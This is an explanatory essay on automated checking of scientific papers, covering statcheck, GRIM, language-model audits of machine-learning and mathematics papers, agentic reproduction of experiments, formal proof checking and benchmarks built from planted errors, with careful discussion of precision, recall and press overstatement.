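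In Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*, Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop said it was irritating to be emailed about a paper with zero errors. Statcheck flagged two results in another of Bishop's papers. A missing degrees-of-freedom figure needed fixing, but the p-values appeared accurate. Bishop would have accepted a checker that was right 99% of the time, but not 90%.

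The executive board of the German Psychological Society, in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), objected that authors had no chance to verify or answer statcheck's reports before they appeared, and that false reports were hard to remove. It wanted authors to see each flag before it was published. It also wanted nobody to use statcheck in scientific articles or public postings until its error rate was known.

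The developers replied in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016), which described the PubPeer project as Hartgerink's own but defended public discussion because their private letters to authors about errors had not led to any documented corrections. In a separate reply with the same title, Hartgerink (2016) pointed out that authors could comment on the reports. One research team had discovered wrong degrees of freedom and a typing error from its report, and one member called the report a "great service". He had also learned that the version of statcheck used for the scan misread one type of result in 151 papers, and was rescanning the collection to post corrections.

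The private letters failed, which is a good reason to publish confirmed errors but not unconfirmed ones. Sending an email after the posting doesn't meet the Society's main objection. Hartgerink told Retraction Watch that people should always check statcheck's results by hand, yet the reports went up without that check. A Retraction Watch reader suggested posting reports on 1,000 articles first, fixing any bugs, and then quadrupling the number each round.

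### The dispute over accuracy

Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist whose papers were among those flagged, argued in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) that the program has a more basic fault, which is that it cannot handle corrected p-values. Researchers who run many tests often adjust their p-values to guard against chance findings. The Huynh-Feldt correction changes the degrees of freedom when the data violate a test's assumptions, but researchers customarily report the original degrees of freedom. In both cases the p-value no longer matches the numbers beside it, so Statcheck tends to flag papers that make a necessary correction and clear papers that omit it.

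Nuijten and colleagues had considered this problem negligible because only 96 of their 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction. The developers' later validation, *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), found that corrections were more common than that but did not explain most of the inconsistencies that statcheck flagged. In articles selected for five types of correction, 97 of 798 inconsistencies (12%) were associated with the correction, though for one type the share was a third. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) reprints these figures.

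The validation also compared statcheck with a hand-checked set of 1,120 significant results from 48 articles. Statcheck could read 685 of these results. The developers counted errors under two definitions. The strict one also counts any p-value printed as .000, since a p-value can't be exactly zero, and any Huynh-Feldt result printed with uncorrected degrees of freedom.

| What counts as an error | Search for one-sided tests | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Errors missed among results read |
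|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any inconsistency | Off | 34 | 26 | 57% | 0 |
| Any inconsistency | On | 29 | 19 | 60% | 5 |
| Any inconsistency, strict | Off | 52 | 8 | 87% | 0 |
| Any inconsistency, strict | On | 47 | 1 | 98% | 5 |
| Gross inconsistency | Off | 8 | 6 | 57% | 0 |
| Gross inconsistency | On | 7 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Statcheck's developers reported an accuracy between 96.2% and 99.9%. Schmidt used the same data and calculated a precision of 60.4% and a recall of 51.8%. Both sets of figures are correct. Accuracy is high mainly because most of the p-values were right. Schmidt's recall is low because it includes errors in the results that statcheck never read, while the developers' recall of at least 85.3% covers only errors in the results it did read.

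The disagreement about precision is over 18 results, seven printed as .000 and eleven with the Huynh-Feldt correction. They count as errors if every p-value should be recomputable from the page, but probably not if the question is whether the researchers made a mistake. The choice of definition made no difference for errors that could change a conclusion. With the one-sided search on, all seven flags for such errors were correct, but seven is too few to establish a rate.

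Pleunes also found that the validation's table listed five wrong flags when there was only one, and the developers corrected the table.

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 invented snippets of text. Statcheck skipped results with a semicolon instead of a comma, with square brackets, or with an extra space. It also misread many unfamiliar statistics as results of a chi-square test, a standard test on counts. Böschen tried "A(12)=.3, p<.05" with each of the 52 upper- and lowercase letters in place of the "A", and statcheck treated 43 of them as chi-square results. Böschen wrote a competing extraction program, and invented snippets don't show how often these failures occur in real papers. The tests do show that a typing error can make statcheck miss a result, so an author can't take the absence of flags as proof that the reported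 statistics are correct.

### What happened when journals adopted it

Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, recommends the program to authors before they submit and to peer reviewers. PsychOpen, a nonprofit publisher, has run it on all accepted research articles since early 2017 and asks authors to correct any errors it finds. At this stage, a false flag takes up a few minutes of the author's time and nobody else sees it.

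*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared two journals that adopted statcheck, Psychological Science and the Journal of Experimental Social Psychology, with two similar journals that had not. It covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics from before and after the change. The journals with statcheck had a considerably steeper decline in both ordinary inconsistencies and those that changed whether a result was significant at the .05 level.

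This is rare evidence that a checker improved the published record, and the researchers preregistered their analysis. But the journals chose whether to adopt the program, and editors who adopted it may also have tightened other standards. Psychological Science, for example, was already awarding badges to papers with public data. Errors that statcheck cannot read, such as most of those in tables, could have stayed as common as before.

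### Impossible averages and mislabelled genes

The GRIM test, which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers introduced in 2016, checks reported averages of whole numbers. If 28 people rate their health from 1 to 7, their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so a reported mean of 5.19 is impossible.

With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a mean with a random ending would fail the test 72% of the time. With 90 answers it would fail only 10% of the time, and with 100 or more every ending is possible, so the test is useless.

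A failed test may have an innocent explanation. If one person skipped the question, 27 answers adding up to 140 do give 5.19. A paper can also get 5.19 by averaging all 84 answers from 28 people who each answered three questions. Pleunes recounts that Brown and Heathers once mistook such a combined score for an error, although the paper had described it correctly. The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to find the right sample size and work out which answers the paper averaged. When Pleunes had a language model do this, it missed many of the errors, partly because it did poorly at identifying which means the test applied to.

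Seek & Blastn, by Cyril Labbé, Jennifer Byrne and colleagues, checks gene sequences in papers. Many cancer papers describe switching off a gene with a short piece of genetic material. They print the sequence of that piece and the sequence of a control, which should match no human gene. The program extracts each sequence and its description, then searches a database of known genes for the sequence. It flags a control that matches a human gene, or a sequence that doesn't match the gene it is supposed to switch off.

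In the developers' 2019 test, 38 of the tool's 39 flags were correct in a set of papers they had already studied, but only 31 of 79 were correct in a new set. As with statcheck, much of the difficulty was in extracting the data from the text, in this case the sequences and their descriptions. The developers call the tool semi-automated because a person has to confirm the flags.

### Repeatable flags and their limits

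The same version of statcheck always produces the same flags from the same text and settings, and anyone can trace the reason for each flag. In *Making error detection easier*, Nuijten (2015) notes that the code and every change to it are public. This allowed Schmidt to explain the false alarms and Hartgerink to count the 151 papers affected by one bug. A faulty rule causes the same error in every paper it applies to, but once someone finds the fault, they can find and correct all the affected flags. Lists of errors found by language models, such as the public list of 872 errors in astrophysics papers, have no comparable rule to inspect.

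Recalculation can also suggest that a suspected error is not one. Pleunes suspected an error in a paper that reported the same chi-square value, 20.06, for two different comparisons. In the first, 55 of 72 participants chose a Black candidate over a White one. In the second, 84% chose the candidate with the higher grades when that candidate was Black, and 32% did when that candidate was White. The first comparison does give 20.06. The second also gives 20.06 if the two groups had 38 and 34 people, a split that fits both percentages and the total of 55, so the paper was probably right.

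Pleunes combined the two approaches in a script that uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find the test results and ordinary code to recompute the p-values. It found 805 of 818 eligible results, in a set that excluded eight articles with results in tables. That would beat statcheck's 685 even if measured against all 1,120 results in the developers' test. Under the strict definition, 60 of the script's 64 flags were correct. Three of the four wrong flags arose because the model miscopied a symbol, such as ">" for "<". Pleunes ran every article through the script three times and kept the most frequent output, a precaution that statcheck doesn't need. But the script prints the numbers it extracted, so a reader can compare them with the article and redo the calculation.

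None of these programs can check whether the authors chose a suitable test or measured what they meant to measure. If a researcher invents data and analyzes it with standard software, the results will pass both statcheck and GRIM.

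## AI audits of published papers in machine learning and mathematics

Statcheck finds only errors that someone has written a rule for. A large language model can read a whole paper and look for any kind of mistake, such as a false step in a proof or a sentence that contradicts a table. Researchers tried this on thousands of machine-learning papers in 2025, and mathematicians followed in 2026.

### Nearly five flags per paper

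For *To Err Is Human*, Federico Bianchi and colleagues took a random sample of 2,500 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The sample included 1,600 papers from ICLR and 500 from NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 400 from the journal TMLR. The researchers looked only for "objective" mistakes, those with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, invalid proofs and miscalculations. They did not assess novelty, importance or writing quality.

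OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the paper and lists suspected mistakes. A second GPT-5 reviewer then removes what it judges to be false positives and marks some of the remaining flags as potentially substantive. A substantive mistake is one that could change a result, alter how readers interpret it, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. Further steps sort the flags by type and suggest corrections. Checking a paper costs less than 50 cents. Both reviewers are the same model, so the second may well repeat some of the first one's misreadings.

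The checker produced an average of 4.66 flags per paper and flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 papers, or 99.2%. Just over half of the flags concerned mathematics or formulas. The share of papers with at least one substantive flag was 23.8% at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% in TMLR.

Many of the mistakes are small. One paper describes running 500 optimisation steps, but its table lists 1,000. Other mistakes could mislead readers, such as one paper's claim that a public dataset has 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million. Both GPT-5 and the human reviewer marked this mistake as substantive. GPT-5 had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from its training.

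Some mistakes undermine a paper's main results. A 2020 paper on optimal control compares a rule that always picks one particular action with a rule that picks at random from a continuous range. The proof needs the ratio of their probabilities, but this ratio doesn't exist. According to the human reviewer, the mistake invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

### How many of the flags were right

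The researchers reviewed 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The false positives came mostly from unusual notation and faulty PDF-to-text conversion. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root from a correct formula, and GPT-5 flagged the formula as wrong.

The 60 papers were not typical of the sample, because the researchers picked them at random from the papers with at least one substantive flag, about 27% of the total. Nobody reviewed any flags from the other 1,800 or so. Precision on those papers could be lower if the checker is more reliable about serious mistakes, or higher because a badly converted formula can look like a serious mistake. If only half the flags on those papers were right, precision across the whole sample would be about 60%, and the average paper would have 2.8 correct flags instead of 3.9. Even then, most papers would probably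 contain at least one real mistake, usually a minor one.

The reviewers had also built the checker and written the study. They could read GPT-5's explanation for each flag, and a persuasive explanation can make a doubtful flag look right. A stricter test would have used outside reviewers and mixed in some flags known to be false.

Some of the confirmations, however, are easy for anyone to verify. GPT-5 flagged an unjustified step in a 2021 paper's proof that a certain kind of neural network for graphs never gives two different graphs the same representation. The reviewer then found two different graphs, each with two unconnected nodes, that such a network can represent identically, so the theorem is false.

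The reviewers and GPT-5 often disagreed about how serious a mistake was. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, GPT-5 had marked 76 as substantive and the reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were marked by both. The study doesn't report how many of the 53 rejected flags GPT-5 had marked as substantive, so readers can't work out how many papers contain a real substantive mistake.

The study's abstract also overstates how often the checker can repair the mistakes it finds. It reports a correct fix for 75.8% of identified mistakes, but this is 157 of the 207 fixes that GPT-5 proposed. The researchers tested it on 240 mistakes and it proposed no fix for 33 of them, so it correctly fixed 65%.

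To measure recall, the researchers inserted 90 errors into copies of five papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, instead used real errors from 245 papers that had been withdrawn from arXiv with a note saying what was wrong. About half the papers were in mathematics. OpenAI's o3, the best of the models they tested in mid-2025, identified the admitted error in about half the papers, although it could list up to five problems for each. Two AI models judged whether o3 had found the right error. One judged that it had in 80% of the papers and the other in 50%, and Zhang and Abernethy counted only the cases where both agreed. Newer models would probably do better, but an audit that relies on a single AI judge could easily produce a misleading number.

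Bianchi and colleagues consider their count of mistakes conservative because the checker misses some. If the checker's measured precision and recall held for the whole sample, the average paper would contain 3.9 mistakes that the checker found and another 2.6 that it missed, which would support their view. However, neither rate was measured on a typical set of papers and errors.

### Are papers getting worse?

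The average number of flags per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Part of the rise could reflect longer files. NeurIPS didn't require authors to put appendices in the main PDF until 2024–2025, and the change gave the checker more pages to examine.

The researchers therefore ran the checker again on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. Both the average number of flags and the share of papers with a substantive flag still increased, so appendices can't be the whole explanation, at least for NeurIPS. But ten pages from 2025 may contain more equations and results than ten pages from 2021, and the researchers didn't adjust for that. They also reported one precision figure for all years together, so some of the increase could come from false positives.

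### From "flagged" to "wrong"

The study sometimes describes flags as confirmed mistakes. Its results section states that published AI papers "contain an average of 4.66 mistakes", but 4.66 is the average number of flags per paper before any correction for false positives.

In August 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI published 程浅's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, a headline that translates roughly as "AI rechecks 100 years of papers! 99.2% of top journals have problems". The 99.2% refers to papers from two conferences and one journal, all published in 2018 or later. The 100 years comes from a separate story in the same article, about a chemist who used AI to find a wrong boiling point in the old literature.

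The article is more careful than its headline in places. It first reports, correctly, that the checker flagged at least one problem in 99.2% of papers. But it later says that 99.2% of papers contain at least one error, and on that basis advises students looking for a research topic to search old papers for anomalies. Near the end, it gives the precision and the miss rate, and adds that people must review the output.

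### Running the experiments again

Reading a paper can't establish whether its experiments produce the reported results. In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an audit on its blog in which AI agents reran the experiments. It covered all 168 papers that ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, selected for talks that year from 23,918 submissions.

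A Chinese news article, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), describes how the agents download the code, models and data, set up the software, run the experiments, and compare each result with the claim in the paper. SAI completed re-runs for 105 papers, about as many as had public code. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. 程浅 gives the same two counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Out of either total, fewer than one paper in ten passed the 80% mark.

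Press coverage also made these results sound more dramatic. 程浅 opens by reporting that 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced. This is 92 minus 34, so it includes papers where the agents reproduced up to 40% of the claims. The news site Huxiu republished 机器之心's article and wrote in the page title that only 8% of top conference papers could be fully reproduced, although a paper needed only a little over 80% of its claims reproduced to be among the eight.

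A failed reproduction doesn't show that a claim is false. In the median paper, the agents reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims. When SAI left out experiments that the agents never ran, stopped early or could not fit on their hardware, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. In many of the other failures, the code was missing files, lacked proper instructions or relied on outdated software. Four papers used AI models that have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

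Some findings do point to faults in the papers. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version the authors released had trained 6.31%. Another paper printed a table of reliability scores from an AI judge, but its code contained neither the judge nor any script that could produce the numbers. The table is therefore unsupported, though its numbers could still be correct.

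Re-running is also expensive. SAI estimated a median cost of about $8,900 for a complete re-run of one paper at public cloud prices. For 17 papers the estimate exceeded $100,000, and for one it was nearly $2.2 million. The median is almost 18,000 times the price of having GPT-5 read the paper. Papers without public code cannot be checked this way, so authors who share their code expose themselves to criticism that others avoid.

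The agent itself may also be at fault. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had agents attempt twelve replications across four papers, and the agents matched all 158 recorded targets. Results were more mixed at a 19-day event run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results, so at least one team in each case must have made a mistake or run a different test.

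An automated judge checked the participants' reports, according to the organisers' page, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. Some of these reports were based on very little evidence. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, one participant tried a different model on ten maths problems, described the test as a "faithful" proxy for the paper's claims, and expected to earn two points.

Comparing a paper with its code takes less work than repeating the full experiments. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues did this for 100 randomly chosen papers, 87 of which had retrievable code, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their agents reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between what the paper describes and what the code does. The agents linked each finding to the relevant places in the paper and the code, and wrote small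 test programs to support about half of the findings.

Eleven machine-learning researchers then judged 120 of the findings. They rated 1.7% as incorrect, and 10% as either incorrect or trivial. At least seven of these researchers were not among the study's four authors, so this review was more independent than the one in *To Err Is Human*. The better score doesn't prove that the checker is better, because missing files and mismatched numbers are easier to establish than invalid proofs.

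### Searching for counterexamples

A single counterexample can refute a theorem. If a paper states that something holds for every whole number and a checker finds that it fails for 2, readers can confirm this by doing the calculation for 2, without having to trust the checker.

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, and colleagues looked for false theorems in arXiv papers as part of a study for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. They had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and sorted by severity. Gehrunger summarises the study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

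| Most serious finding | Posted January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | Posted August to September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the intended meaning is clear, but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The 1.46% is only two papers. If the earlier rate had held, there would have been about eight, and chance would produce two or fewer only about 1% of the time. The share of papers with no counterexample also rose sharply, so the drop is probably not due to chance alone.

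Gehrunger's main explanation is that some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from August and September acknowledged using AI, and many colleagues have told Gehrunger that they check their drafts this way. If this is right, AI checking has already kept some false theorems out of the literature, much as statcheck seems to have reduced errors at the journals that adopted it. Unlike the statcheck study, this one had no comparison group of authors who didn't use AI.

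Gehrunger also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped write, in which case the fall would partly reflect lower recall. Even the first explanation makes the audit less useful as a measure of quality. If authors and auditors use similar models, authors remove the errors those models can find and leave those the models tend to miss. The true error rate may therefore have fallen by less than the table suggests.

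Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, worked on a smaller scale and reviewed every flag personally. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports that AI flagged a mistake in five of a few dozen published papers, and all five mistakes were real. Some of the flags were counterexamples to published theorems. One mistake was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where a proof described some of its functions incorrectly, although the theorem still seems to hold. A co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier, but the published proof still contains it.

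Five out of five is encouraging but doesn't establish high precision. A checker whose flags were right only 55% of the time would get five in a row right about once in twenty tries. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

The flags took little time to review. Castillo-Ramirez estimates that confirming that a lemma fails in a particular case takes a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. It is less clear what should happen next, because journals rarely publish corrections and many known mistakes are never written down. Castillo-Ramirez would like each paper to have a public record of reported mistakes, showing which ones someone has confirmed and which the authors have fixed. Journals could also run an AI check on each submission and pass any concrete objections to the referees.

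### Proofs that a computer can check

When a search for counterexamples finds nothing, the theorem may still be false, or it may be true but have a faulty proof. Formal proof checking in Lean can settle this. An author or AI model first has to rewrite the theorem and its proof so that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program then checks each step against those rules, rather than estimating whether the argument looks right, as GPT-5 does.

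A counterexample shows that a theorem is false, but failing to find one proves little. A proof that passes Lean's check shows that the formal theorem is true, but the theorem may still be true if Lean rejects the proof, which may only be missing a step.

Lean can't determine whether a formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal version would say that for every number N, there is such a pair above N. If the author leaves out "above N", the statement only requires one pair to exist, and Lean would correctly accept 3 and 5 as proof.

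Checking that the formal statement and any new definitions it uses match the original problem is usually far less work than reading the whole proof, but people can get it wrong or put it off. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, built a set of 68 open problems with formal statements in Lean. It took 50 of the statements from a Google project and had AI write the other 18. These 18 are fairly simple and passed an initial review, but Epoch warns that they may still contain errors because its staff are not Lean experts.

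In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within a day of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

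Castillo-Ramirez thinks that formalising every paper would be too slow and expensive, and that most papers don't need it. AI models can write formal proofs, as the certificates in OpenAI's release show, and the cost should fall as they write more of them. Formalisation could then catch many of the mathematical mistakes in machine-learning papers, such as the false theorem about graphs, but it would not reveal whether an experiment ran for 500 steps or 1,000.

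## Testing the checkers with planted errors

Measuring a checker's recall requires papers with known errors, so researchers insert errors into existing papers, record where each one is, and count how many the checker finds. Bianchi and colleagues did this with 90 errors in papers they had co-written, and other researchers ran larger tests in 2026.

Suppose a researcher edits the report of the zinc trial to say that the nurses chose whether to take the tablets, but leaves in the conclusion that zinc prevented colds. A judge, usually another language model, compares the checker's flags with the researcher's list of planted errors. The judge counts a flag as a catch if it warns that the nurses who chose zinc may have been healthier to begin with.

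Recall is then simple to calculate, but precision is much harder. The checker might also flag how the trial counted colds, which isn't on the list of planted errors but may be a real flaw in the original report. Treating every unlisted flag as false would penalize the checker for finding real errors, while ignoring unlisted flags would give a perfect score to a program that flagged every sentence. Planted errors also make the base rate artificial, because every test paper contains at least one.

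One partial remedy is to include material without planted errors. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes such a test for scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes. An automatic gate and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the 65 defects. When the developers compared several models as the reviewer, the models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached review and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 harmless changes.

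The developers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught the most defects and also rejected the most harmless changes. If one change in 20 were defective, only about 8% of its rejections would be correct. The reviewer rejected two of the 46 defective changes for reasons other than the planted defect, so the catches also had to be checked.

### One error per paper

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports the highest recall so far. Between January and April 2026, the two University of Zurich economists' project used AI to write 1,000 policy evaluation papers, which estimate the effects of measures such as taxes, subsidies and laws. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much, so the economists wanted to use an automated checker, but first they had to find out whether one could be trusted.

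They began by writing a codebook of errors called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). They imagine a researcher who reports in a paper that she downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, ran a particular kind of regression, and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each claim is either true or false, so a reliable checker should catch an error in any of them. The codebook is at version 0.92, and they expect to keep revising it, as doctors do with the International Classification of Diseases.

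Their benchmark measures how often a checker finds a known error of a kind that the codebook covers. They tested 80 configurations on papers with one such error each. The first "reasoning" models missed about 70% of the errors. By February 2026, about eighteen months later, the best models missed about 17%, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol missed 1%.

The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell about 90-fold within a year, and the lowest cost of reaching 20% fell more than 400-fold in eight months. A checker that finds a fifth of the errors isn't much use alone, but Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that combinations of checkers, built largely from models anyone can download, were very cost-effective.

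The 99% recall applies only to papers with a single error. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one, perhaps because a model that has found one serious problem searches less carefully for the next. Real papers often contain several errors. In the audit by Bianchi and colleagues, reviewers confirmed more than four mistakes per paper in the 60 papers they examined.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also had an expert, Bente Presse, judge whether the findings of one checker, Codex 5.5, were valid. This is the right way to measure precision, but Codex 5.5 was only the checker with the highest recall when they set up that part of the study. The precision of Codex 5.6 Sol, the checker that reached 99%, is therefore unknown. It may be low, since GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently the same underlying model, wrongly rejected more than half of the harmless changes in the astrophysics test.

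Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the checker's confidence scores too poorly calibrated for an editor to accept the most confident verdicts and send only the rest to a person. If flags marked as 95% certain were right only 80% of the time, an editor who accepted 1,000 of them unread would let through 200 false flags instead of the expected 50.

### Ten errors per paper

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 categories covering statistics, measurement, causal claims and how far a result generalises. The models caught almost every error in the first set, so Litvak made later versions harder by deleting text as well as altering it. Litvak removed a statistical transformation that the analysis required from one paper, and the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main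 measure from another.

Litvak tested general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
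| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

The best score, 71, is hardly comparable with the 99% in the other test, because Litvak used older models, put ten errors in each paper instead of one, and made the errors harder after the models had done too well. A test adjusted in this way can help compare systems, but its scores depend on how hard the tester made it. Litvak does cite a similar result from Chenhao Tan's research group at Chicago, whose best setup found 71.6% of the errors inserted into papers from eight subject areas.

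Some of the planted errors may also be faulty. Litvak built the benchmark with Claude's help and only spot-checked its 100 errors. A language model matched comments to errors, and Litvak checked only a few of the results.

Seven of the errors, all of them omissions, were missed by every system. For example, Litvak had deleted two statements from one paper. One told readers whether the researchers had preregistered the study, that is, published their plan in advance, and the other said that they had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

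Omissions are hard to catch because there is no statement for the checker to contradict. Litvak cites an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both versions of the text. A checker could catch more omissions by working through a list of everything a paper should disclose, but it would also flag many honest papers whose authors had left something out. An editor would then have to decide whether a missing statement counts as an error.

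### Pooling several checkers

When all their comments were pooled, the general-purpose models caught 91 of Litvak's 100 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times added nothing. Refine.ink added the most to the best single model's catches, but it cost nearly $9 per error caught, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5.

Litvak did not measure false positives, but the table gives rough limits on how many comments a reviewer of the pooled output would have to read. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments. If each catch was a single comment, 589 were about planted errors and 3,052 were about something else. Many of the 3,052 probably repeat one another, but merging the repeats would still leave at least about 638, because GPT-5.5 without reasoning made that many by itself. The best single system made 441. Some of these comments will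 be correct, since the original papers had faults of their own.

Someone reading only the best system's output would read about seven comments for each planted error found. Pooling the systems' output finds 22 more planted errors, but the reader would have to go through 10 to 142 more comments for each, depending on how much the systems repeat one another.

The general effect is easy to calculate for checkers whose mistakes are independent. If each of *k* checkers has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of true claims, then for the pool:

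recall = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

share of true claims wrongly flagged = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

In the earlier example of a million claims, pooling two of the original checkers raises recall from 90% to 99% but lowers precision from 27% to 17%. Pooling five lowers precision to 8%. Keeping only the flags that two checkers share raises precision, but it discards every error that only one checker caught, and pooling is meant to catch those errors.

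Real checkers share some of their mistakes, so pooling them adds fewer false flags than the formula predicts, but also less recall. Litvak's results clearly show the smaller gain in recall. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed a typical error about once in 6,500 cases, but they all missed the same seven in 100. Adding more models of the same kind would probably catch few of these seven.

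### Comparison with human reviewers

Planted errors can also be used to compare models with people. In October 2026, Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues posted a preprint that reuses a 2008 experiment in which 607 peer reviewers assessed three clinical trial reports containing deliberate errors in method, such as a flawed procedure for randomly assigning patients to groups. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors. Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* ("The end of errors in medical papers?") reports that Rust's team tested 15 models, which found between 53% and 96%.

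The models could have seen the 2008 experiment in training, so the researchers added a second set, made up of randomised trials from 2026 with the same 14 types of error. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 99% of the errors in these newer papers, so memory of the 2008 material is unlikely to explain its success. Гоменюк (2026) reports figures of 94% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86% for GPT-6 Luna in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (roughly, "Large language models beat people at detecting methodological errors in clinical studies"). The models' average review times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

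Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key, with the reviewers' identities hidden. The key limited how much the judges could favour a model from their own company, but they still had to decide whether a vague criticism matched an error listed in the key. Zhang and Abernethy's two AI judges disagreed widely on a similar task.

The human baseline is also hard to interpret, because the 2008 reviewers didn't know that anyone had planted errors. A reviewer who finds that the randomisation failed may see no need to list eight more problems before recommending rejection. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes what is probably the same experiment, in which reviewers found on average three of nine significant errors and nearly a quarter found one or none. Reviewers told to search for every fault would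 presumably have done better. But journals rely on ordinary reviews, and the gap between 27% and 96% is so large that different instructions probably explain only part of it.

Гоменюк, a medical journalist, says that an error in a paper doesn't mean the study was fundamentally flawed, and would treat the models as a kind of spellchecker for authors.

### How common each kind of error is

Recall measured on planted errors depends on the mix of errors the researchers chose. Suppose a checker finds 95% of arithmetic mistakes and 20% of study design flaws. Its overall recall is 87.5% if nine in ten errors are arithmetic mistakes, but 27.5% if nine in ten are design flaws. Litvak drew errors evenly from the categories on the list, but nobody knows how often each kind occurs in real psychology papers.

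Litvak suggests using the catch rate for planted errors to estimate how many errors real papers contain. If checkers catch only 10% of the planted errors of some type, real papers should contain about ten times as many errors of that type as the checkers find there. Someone needs to confirm the flags first, because the correction would otherwise multiply false positives by ten as well. The method also fails for any type of error that no checker catches, such as some of the omissions.

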